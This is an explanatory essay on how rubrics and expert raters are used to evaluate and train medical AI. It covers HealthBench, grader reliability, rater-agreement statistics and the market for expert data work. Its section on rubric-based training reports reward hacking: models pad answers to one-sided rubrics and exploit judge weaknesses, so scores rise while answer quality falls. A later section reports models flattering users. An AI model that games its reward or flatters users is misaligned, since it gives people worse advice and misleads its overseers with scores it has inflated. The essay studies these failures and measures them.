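In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries and assembled 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. According to TechRound, the doctors' rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation.

Most criteria belong to a single conversation. Another 34, the "consensus criteria", recur across many conversations, and more than one doctor validated them. They cover behaviour that matters in many cases, such as sending people to emergency care when they need it. Every criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. The negative ones describe things an answer should not do, so meeting one of them is bad. The score for an answer is

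$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total points of all criteria the answer meets}}{\text{total points of the positive criteria}}$$

Suppose the rubric for the fever question gives 7 points for asking the baby's age and 5 for listing symptoms that need urgent care, and takes away 6 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. A reply that asks the age and recommends aspirin but leaves out the symptoms gets 7 − 6 = 1 point out of a possible 12, or 0.08. Without the aspirin it would get 7 out of 12, or 0.58. With these weights, asking the baby's age slightly more than makes up for recommending aspirin, which the doctor who chose them may not have intended.

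*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a HealthBench example in which a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop and falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It takes away 10 if the response never says to call for help. The company's own assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help. It scored −3 out of 25, which Ravichandran and colleagues round up to zero.

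The two criteria about calling for help overlap, so a response that leaves it out loses 20 points in total. That seems reasonable here, since together they add points for an early warning, leave the score unchanged for a late one and deduct points for none. But criteria can also overlap by accident, so that one fact is counted twice. The Chinese clinicians had a rule against scoring the same medical claim twice.

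Doctors can't read every answer from every new model, so OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. To check this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from 186 of the doctors on whether answers met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 achieved a macro F1 of 0.709 against these judgements.

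F1 combines two measures. For "met" verdicts, precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that match the doctor's, and recall is the share of the doctors' "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common answer. Doctors judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

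So the grader's score of 0.709 is much better than a lazy grader's score but well short of perfect. Two doctors agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and the grader agreed with doctors about as often. Some of the disagreement comes from conversations that leave out information a doctor would need.

That is a decent result for a grader, but it covers only the 34 shared criteria. Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of clotting factor, and the grader could be better or worse at those. Matching doctors as well as they match each other also may not make the grader as reliable as a group of doctors, because one doctor's quirks may cancel out another's over thousands of conversations, while a single grader repeats its mistakes in all of them.

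HealthBench quickly became less useful for comparing the latest models. In 2025 OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its reasoning model o3. In November 2026 *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that assembles medical benchmarks into an index, ran HealthBench on eight current models, from GPT-6 Astra down to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. It left HealthBench out of the index because the standard deviation of the eight scores was no more than 4 points, not because of its separate rule for tests on which the best models score 85 or more. The scores may be close because the models have all learned the same things, or because the remaining points depend on criteria that the grader applies inconsistently.

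The index includes HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026. Its 525 cases are questions that clinicians themselves asked a chatbot. GPT-5.4 grades the answers, and scores are adjusted for length. The test still separates models, and scores also vary by specialty and task. GPT-6 Astra scores 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology but 56.5 in paediatrics. Among the top ten models in the index, the median score is 69.1 for communicating with patients and 47.0 for medical calculations.

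Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on the test, while OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, a report by Becker's. OpenAI made both the test and the winning product. About a third of the cases came from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in models. The doctors' low score is surprising because doctors wrote the rubrics. A plausible explanation is that a rubric mostly counts what an answer includes, and a doctor writing to another doctor leaves out a lot that the colleague already knows. If so, the test partly measures how thoroughly an answer is written out.

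### Training on a rubric

Training on a rubric works like RLHF, except that the score for each answer comes from a grader marking the criteria as met or not, instead of from a reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a typical formula for the reward on prompt $x$ and answer $y$:

$$R(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Negative criteria need some care. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reverses them, so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the bad behaviour. Under that rule the fever reply with the aspirin gets 7 points out of 18, or 0.39, compared with 0.08 under HealthBench's own rule. The same doctor's criteria can therefore make a dangerous reply look mediocre or nearly worthless, depending on a choice that the doctor probably never hears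 about.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an influential early paper, found that training on weighted criteria improved HealthBench scores substantially more than training on a judge's single overall rating, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026). Researchers have since trained models on HealthBench itself. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, trains on 4,000 of its conversations and tests on the other 1,000. That split shows whether a model has learned more than the particular conversations it trained on, but it can't reveal anything the rubrics consistently leave out, because the test rubrics leave it out too.

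*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) looked for that kind of damage by scoring the trained models on physician criteria held out of training. Coverage, meaning how much of the expected content an answer contains, rose by 5 points, but appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. This happened in models of two sizes and in every repetition of the experiment. When two AI judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters, which is several pages of text, and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

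The models earned easy points by adding paragraphs. If a rubric mostly lists things to include, another paragraph can add points and rarely loses any. The answer can get worse even if each criterion is sensible and the grader applies every one correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the same judge for both sets of criteria, so the gap between the results came from the criteria.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* supports this explanation. In its own rubrics, 90.2% of the criteria rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% rewarded its absence. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, and the effects were weaker when the same experiments were run with them. More penalties would probably help, but experts would have to anticipate how a model might go wrong, and few doctors would think to penalize an answer for running to 10,000 characters.

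A model can also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* measures this by grading each answer twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger judge from a different family of models. It then calculates the fraction of criteria that the first judge marks as met and the second rejects. A rising fraction suggests that the model is learning the first judge's weaknesses. The stronger judge can also be wrong, as the paper acknowledges. A better grader reduces this problem but does not fix a rubric that omits something important. Someone, preferably an expert in the subject, has to read whole answers without the rubric to find such omissions.

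### The market for expertise

According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, which works out to about $133 each. Mercor has since raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double that of a year earlier, and says it has more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. If both headcounts are right, fewer than one in a hundred of those experts has work on a given day. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

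The workers usually don't know whom they are working for. Projects have code names, and managers refer only to "the client". Contracts forbid workers who find out the client's name from telling anyone, including colleagues. In public forums, workers invent code names for the code names, so a project called Raven becomes Poe. Nobody told Katya which company's model she was training or what the project was for. She liked the work and the pay, and she was saving for the first and last month's rent on a flat. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone it was over.

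Her experience was fairly typical of the people in Dzieza's report in 凤凰网. Nearly all of them said projects demanded more as they went on, while time limits and pay shrank. Katya later joined a project almost identical to her first, but she had to defeat the model as well as write the rubric, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. In Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler described being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

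Journalists tend to hear from people with complaints, and a lawyer earning $400 an hour on a project without problems has little reason to contact them. But the accounts agree closely with each other, and the union survey found similar problems among general data workers. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained enough to do. Both the union and its respondents have a stake in the survey's results, and few of the respondents were the kind of professional Mercor advertises for.

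There is some direct evidence that these conditions affect the data. A retail expert had to write requests that a model couldn't answer, and the time limit for each fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, make it sound more human. The data companies strictly forbid using chatbots this way, and the client was presumably paying for human expertise. Nobody outside those companies can say how common the practice is, and people who do it well are hard to catch.

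Another worker, Chris, turned off the timer while reading instructions and whenever a task ran over the limit, and finished the work unpaid. Even if his rubrics were excellent, the company's records would show less time than the job took, which could persuade a manager to shorten the limit again.

The rest is conjecture, although some of it is quite plausible. Experts in a hurry probably write vaguer criteria and forget the penalties, which seem to keep a model from padding its answers. Secrecy could also do harm, because workers who don't know a project's purpose have to guess who the reader will be. The right rubric for the fever question, for example, depends on whether the reader is a parent or a nurse. Sudden cancellations break up groups of workers just as they have learned to apply the instructions in the same way. But the data companies review the work, and a careful review might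 catch most of the resulting mistakes.

The companies could find out fairly cheaply by giving the same tasks to similar experts with a limit of either eight hours or three and a half, then putting every rubric through the test with the best and worst notes. If the rubrics written under the shorter limit failed much more often, that limit would save less than it appears to.

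## Measuring agreement between raters and deciding what to do with disagreement

Even a careful rubric is of little use if two doctors apply it to the same answer and reach different scores. Developers can check for this by having several raters score some answers independently and comparing the results. How developers should handle the differences depends on the cause, which is rarely clear from the statistics alone.

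### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items that raters judge the same way. Suppose two doctors each decide whether 100 answers are acceptable. They both accept 70, both reject 10 and disagree on the other 20, with each doctor accepting 10 that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is 80%.

That sounds good, but each doctor accepts 80 of the 100 answers, so they would often agree even if neither had read them. Two people who accept 80% of answers at random will both accept 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the doctors get from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

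$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

Kappa is hard to interpret when almost every item gets the same judgement. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters scored 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions about surgery. On two clinical rubrics, they gave identical scores to all but two answers (98.2% agreement), yet kappa was only 0.491, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 1. The raters may have been excellent, but the sample had too little variety to test them. Publishing raw agreement and the spread of scores alongside kappa helps readers interpret it.

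Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a related statistic, Fleiss's kappa, for larger groups in which everyone rates everything, and Krippendorff's alpha when each rater sees only some of the items. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

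For the two doctors, alpha is about 0.38, almost the same as kappa. Alpha also works for ordered scales, where it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

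$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. The one for raters is large if some raters are stricter than others across the board, and the last covers everything else, including carelessness and opinions about particular answers. Averaging several raters shrinks the last two terms. If one rater's reliability is $R_1$, the reliability of an average of $k$ raters is

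$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians scored the overall quality of 288 pieces of diabetes advice. One clinician's scores had a reliability of 0.272, and the average of three clinicians' scores had a reliability of 0.529, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Averages are more repeatable, meaning that another three clinicians of the same kind would produce similar averages, but they aren't necessarily more correct.

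### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Mental health is a hard test for expert raters because no laboratory result can settle their disagreements. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 prompts from imaginary users, covering ten kinds of risk such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or colluding with delusions. Four chatbots answered each prompt. Three certified psychiatrists then scored all 360 answers on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm, using five-point scales with a written description of each score. They practised and discussed the scales in a 90-minute session beforehand, and they didn't know which chatbot wrote each answer.

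The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how well an answer made clear the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening, all below the usual minimum of 0.40 for "fair" reliability. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised most factors to fair, but boundaries reached only 0.223.

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed a lot about answers related to ADHD as well as those related to suicide and self-harm. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where it matters most. They measured how far apart the scores for an answer were, as a mean absolute deviation in points on a five-point scale. It was 0.598 for answers that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for answers that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. It was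 slightly higher than any of these, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points.

In interviews afterwards, the experts described different priorities. Expert A, who gave an average score of 4.19, first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly generous to answers that couldn't. Expert B, who averaged 3.76, cared about whether the person would seek help, and thought that a safe but cold answer might make someone close the chat and never try again. Expert C, who averaged 3.64, emphasised culture and how little information a chatbot has about a user's circumstances.

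On boundaries, C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. Alpha can be negative just because one rater is stricter than another, so this result doesn't mean that C disliked the answers A liked best. For example, if one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is close to −1, although neither has reversed the other's ranking. A stricter rater can still choose the same answer from a pair, so preference comparisons would remove some of this disagreement. The study collected only scores, so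 it can't show how much.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies and that better rubrics or longer training won't fix this. The first half is convincing for boundaries, where A and C each gave a clear reason that matches their scores. (It is less convincing for harm. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor and later as the most harmful score on the two harm factors. C gave the highest scores there, so under the first description C thought the answers the least harmful.)

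The second half goes too far, because A and C would surely agree on whether an answer contains the words "I'm an AI", and a rubric could make that a separate criterion. They would still disagree about how many points it should earn, but that is a question of value, which the developer could put to people directly instead of having each psychiatrist answer it privately 360 times, as this rubric did.

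### 186 doctors and yes-or-no criteria

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement among the 186 doctors whose verdicts OpenAI had used to check HealthBench's grader. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Two doctors answering at random, but saying "met" as often as the real ones did, would disagree on about 35% of cases. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, close to the kappa for the two doctors with 100 answers.

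They then divided up the variance in the yes-or-no labels. Which doctor gave the label explained 2.4% of it, and which criterion was being judged explained 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. Seven doctors had unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the length of the answer also explained little of the disagreement.

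The 81.8% includes both unexplained disagreement between doctors and differences between answers that the doctors agreed on. Some answers meet a criterion that others fail, and the statistical model had no separate term for this. Based on the rough kappa, about 20 of the 82 points are differences between answers that both doctors could see. The remaining 60 or so are disagreement about particular cases, which is still most of the variance.

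Borgohain and Mariathas did find one useful clue, which is that raters disagreed more often when a conversation was missing information. Doctors had separately labelled some of HealthBench's conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. The raters split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out information that a doctor would need, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, and the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty.

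The message "My baby has a fever" shows why this might happen. One doctor may imagine a three-week-old and another a ten-month-old, and they would be right to want different answers. But two doctors who know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed can agree that the answer should say so. Missing context still leaves most of the disagreement unexplained, because the labels for uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed.

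### Whether the two studies conflict

The psychiatrists' scores depended heavily on who was rating, while in HealthBench this seemed to matter very little. Part of the difference comes from the size of the panels. One strict rater would make up a third of the three-psychiatrist panel. Three people are also too few to show how much psychiatrists vary in general, and a different three might have agreed much more or even less. The HealthBench estimate is far more stable because it comes from 186 doctors.

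The rating format also affects agreement. A yes-or-no criterion avoids differences caused by habits such as never giving a 5 on a five-point scale. HealthBench's criteria also reflect value judgements made in advance, so raters can agree on a score without sharing those values. For example, a doctor who thinks chatbots send users to emergency care too often can still mark the criterion "sends the user to emergency care" as met.

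The 2.4% also measures only how lenient a doctor is overall. C's strictness about boundaries would barely affect such a figure if C were lenient about other things. Borgohain and Mariathas report that when they let doctors differ in their strictness on particular criteria, these differences accounted for roughly 8% of the variance, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion. So individual standards matter more in HealthBench than the 2.4% suggests, though probably still less than among the three psychiatrists.

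The finding on medical uncertainty is also consistent with the interviews, because doctors can agree about what medicine doesn't know and still disagree about how a chatbot should treat a person in distress. The psychiatrists complained about missing context too. Expert B said of the person receiving the answer, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

The results are therefore compatible, but neither study had raters score the same answer twice, so neither can show how much of the disagreement comes from differing philosophies and how much from raters being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If doctors are anything like that inconsistent about chatbot answers, much of the apparent disagreement between them comes from individual doctors' inconsistency.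 Having each rater rescore 30 answers after a month would be a cheap way to find out.

### Clearer instructions and more context

Some disagreement comes from faults in the task, and it makes sense to fix these before trying more complex methods. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review of studies that use human evaluation, lists vague criteria, neighbouring scores that raters can't tell apart, and too little training for raters.

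Careful instructions may help raters agree, even on the subject that divided the psychiatrists. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company, judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians judged each conversation, using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about safety. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77.

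Their rubric had settled the argument between A and C, because it counts failing to tell the user that the chatbot is an AI as a shortcoming. It had settled many other questions too. The raters also all worked for the company that developed the test and received feedback after every 30 conversations, so the figure probably makes the form look slightly more reliable than it is. Even so, the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. A single serious fault is enough for the worst rating, so this could happen when one clinician noticed a fault that another missed.

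An AI rater using the same form reached an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, while the clinicians reached 0.77 with one another. The higher figure doesn't make the AI better than the clinicians. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that a consensus is easier to agree with than another individual, because combining several experts removes some of their individual quirks. When Bentley and colleagues treated the AI as one more rater, alpha was 0.76.

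Raters usually agree more when the criteria are narrower. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), rubric items specific to a case gave more reproducible results than several broad ratings, such as how clearly the doctor or AI explained things. When *ResearchRubrics* (2025) dropped partial credit, agreement between human and AI raters rose by about 20 percentage points. Some of that gain is automatic, because two options leave fewer ways to disagree than three. *Autorubric* (2026) also found better agreement on yes-or-no criteria than on scaled ones, but notes that the two kinds covered different subjects, so the difference doesn't establish that yes-or-no is the better format.

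Instructions can also remove too much disagreement. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who defined television violence so precisely that their raters agreed very well, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would recognise that definition of violence. For a question of value, instructions can produce agreement by telling raters what to think, which is fine if the developer means to set a policy but misleading if the developer claims to be measuring opinion.

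Adding context is safer because it gives raters more information and still leaves the judgement to them. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations*, using vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" They generated follow-up questions with answers, for example that the user has high blood pressure, and showed these to some raters. Three raters compared each pair of chatbot answers. Without context, an average of 66% to 71% of judgements matched the majority's, depending on the pair of models. That is low, because agreement between just two of the three raters already gives 67%. Compared with no context, agreement was 3 to 5 percentage points higher when only the raters saw the context, and 3 to 9 points higher when the chatbots received it too.

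Only the largest of those gains among human raters was statistically significant. The raters with context also had to check each answer against every stated need before choosing, and this checklist may have helped as much as the context. Still, the result fits the HealthBench finding, and adding the baby's age takes little effort. The main risk is that a developer adds context that real users don't supply, and so collects good data on easier questions than its chatbot will get.

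### Combining judgements of fact

Raters may disagree about whether a response recommends a dangerous dose even when the instructions are clear and they have the context they need. That question has a right answer, so the developer wants the best guess at it. The simplest method is a majority vote. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two raters, and 94% of the cases in HealthBench's judgements had only two doctors.

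Voting also counts a careful specialist the same as someone guessing. The Dawid-Skene model, from 1979, weights raters by their estimated accuracy, and it can do this even when nobody knows the right answers. For the dangerous doses it works like this:

1. Start with a provisional label for each answer, "dangerous" or "safe", for example from a majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and estimate each rater's confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater says "dangerous" or "safe" when each is true. Estimate how common dangerous answers are as well.
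3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is dangerous, given what all its raters said.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, now using the probabilities in place of firm labels, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of the answers are dangerous, Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana calls an answer dangerous and the other two call it safe. Ana's judgement multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Ben's and Carl's each multiply them by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The odds are then 4 to 1, so the answer has an 80% probability of being dangerous, though a majority vote would have labelled it safe. In the next round, this answer counts as 0.8 of a danger that Ana caught and 0.2 of a false alarm.

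*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests using the model when kappa is below 0.6 and there are at least three raters of varying reliability. With only two raters and no other information, the model can't be used to determine which rater is better. Having trusted labels for some items helps a lot. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from 400 human labels when combining the labels of two AI raters. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, kept its trusted labels fixed throughout and estimated the other raters' accuracy against them.

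Multiplying the odds is valid only if the raters' mistakes are independent. If Ben and Carl learned the same wrong dose from the same textbook, the model treats their shared mistake as two independent pieces of evidence, and it may estimate that Ana is the unreliable one. The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that answers fall into categories, which can be a poor fit when quality varies by degrees. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes an alternative, shows that in this case part of the model's error remains however many items it learns from.

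The worst way to misuse the model would be to apply it to questions of value. Given the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries, it would probably estimate that C is inaccurate and give C's scores less weight. But C is applying a different standard quite consistently, and isn't wrong just for being in the minority.

### Keeping differences of value

When people disagree about a question of value, such as whether a remark is sexist, Kraus and Kroll recommend keeping the whole distribution of judgements. If 70 of 100 people find the remark sexist, the developer trains the model to predict 70%, and tests it by measuring how close its predicted split is to the real one.

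This needs a lot of raters for each item, since two raters can only produce 0%, 50% or 100%. It also records how many people disagree but not who they are, which matters once the chatbot has to give somebody an answer. Suppose half of a panel wants the chatbot to give a user in distress a crisis line at once, and the other half wants it to listen, build trust and suggest help later. Both groups give each of three answers a score out of 10, and consider anything below 7 unacceptable.

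| Answer | Crisis-line group | Listening group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the crisis line at once | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Listens first, suggests help later | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Asks two questions, then breaks off and gives the crisis line | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The third answer has the best average rating, although neither group would approve it. One group objects to the delay, and the other thinks that breaking off feels like a rejection. A model trained on the averages would learn to write this third answer. Preference comparisons wouldn't help, because the panel splits evenly on every pair and the reward model would learn to score all three answers equally.

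Compromise is sometimes the right choice. If both groups had given the third answer a 7, for example, it would be the obvious choice for a chatbot that they have to share. Jafari and colleagues warn that averaging psychiatrists' scores could produce incoherent behaviour of this kind, but they didn't train a model, so we don't know how often it happens. They suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start scoring, storing scores by approach, and sending the most disputed kinds of answer to a person for review.

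Researchers can also model each rater. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model then used this "value profile" to predict the person's ratings of new items. For example, on whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, it predicted a 92% chance that a person whose profile stressed individual liberty would answer "moral", and a 94% chance that a person whose profile put the collective good first would answer "immoral".

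Sorensen and colleagues measured a profile's value by how much it reduced prediction error compared with knowing nothing about the rater. On the four larger datasets, the best profiles kept over 70% of the improvement that came from showing the model the rater's actual ratings. That is a good result for a few lines of text, though it doesn't mean that the predictions were 70% accurate. Demographic details such as age and sex added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology helped.

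Raters may not each need their own profile. For ratings of toxic language, sorting people into two groups, broadly the tolerant and the sensitive, kept 60% of the useful information, and eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for everyone. Grouping worked much less well in a dataset of moral judgements. Profiles were also poor at predicting which items would divide people, explaining less than a fifth of the variation in agreement.

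A simpler approach is to ask everyone the same few revealing questions. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans judge which values social media posts expressed. Two people's judgements of a post had an average correlation of 0.201. A model given a person's answers to 25 questions, chosen because people had disagreed about similar items, reached a correlation of 0.334 with that person's judgements. But a version that predicted the consensus, without any information about the person, reached 0.294, so most of the gain over another human rater came from predicting the typical opinion well.

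A profile is a guess about someone's values, and several sets of values could explain the same ratings. People may also not want a company to hold such a guess. If their profile is written in plain text, they could read and correct it, which is hardly possible with the numbers inside a reward model.

Modelling individual raters suits matters of personal taste, such as whether advice should be warm or blunt. It makes no sense for the dangerous dose, because an accurate model of a mistaken doctor would repeat the mistake. The psychiatrists' disagreement falls in between. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis hotline could give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers, but the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know whether the next user will be in danger or just curious, and still has to choose whose standard the chatbot follows.

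## Finding the errors that raters share

Suppose a chatbot tells the parent of a six-week-old baby that a fever of 38.5°C can wait until Monday, and five raters without medical training all mark the answer as accurate. All five are wrong, because a fever at that age needs urgent care. Agreement statistics such as kappa can't reveal this shared error, because they only compare raters with each other. Kappa would be the same if every rater reversed every yes-or-no verdict.

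### Why a majority can stay wrong

If five raters are each right about a question of fact 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the probability that a majority vote is right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.75^k\,0.25^{5-k} \approx 0.26 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.90$$

where the three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five raters are right.

Real raters gain much less from voting. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote only 80.6%, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Details such as how ties were handled may explain a little of the shortfall, but the rest is most likely because raters tend to get the same hard sentences wrong.

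For example, suppose raters are right 85% of the time on the easier four fifths of the sentences and 35% of the time on the hard fifth, which still averages 75%. A majority of five is then right on 97% of the easier sentences but only 24% of the hard ones, or 83% overall, which is fairly close to the real result. A thousand raters would do slightly worse than five, at 80%, because the majority would be wrong on almost every hard sentence. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as voters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

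There is also a formula for how little a group of similar raters adds. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers $k$ raters whose biases have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. Averaging their scores removes as much bias as averaging this number of independent raters:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Twelve raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are about as informative as 1.1 independent raters. Averaging still shrinks the random part of their errors to 0.29 of a single rater's, so the average looks very stable even though it is almost as biased as one rater's judgement.

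Using AI raters doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and AI raters, therefore allows for two explanations whenever raters agree; either the label may be correct or the raters may share a bias.

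### Flattery, style and haste

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiments on flattery. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. In two of the experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined being a person in a dispute taken from Reddit, where other users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot.

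Participants in all three experiments rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, by roughly 9% to 15%. Flattery also made them surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. Participants often made the mistake of describing the flattering models as "objective" or "fair" when the models were only echoing them. Preferring the supportive reply isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because whether someone behaved badly is partly a question of value.

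These people were judging advice about themselves, whereas a paid rater often judges a conversation with someone else. The evidence on ratings used for training is weaker. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then used those features to predict which answer raters chose. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, and raters also favored truthful answers, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

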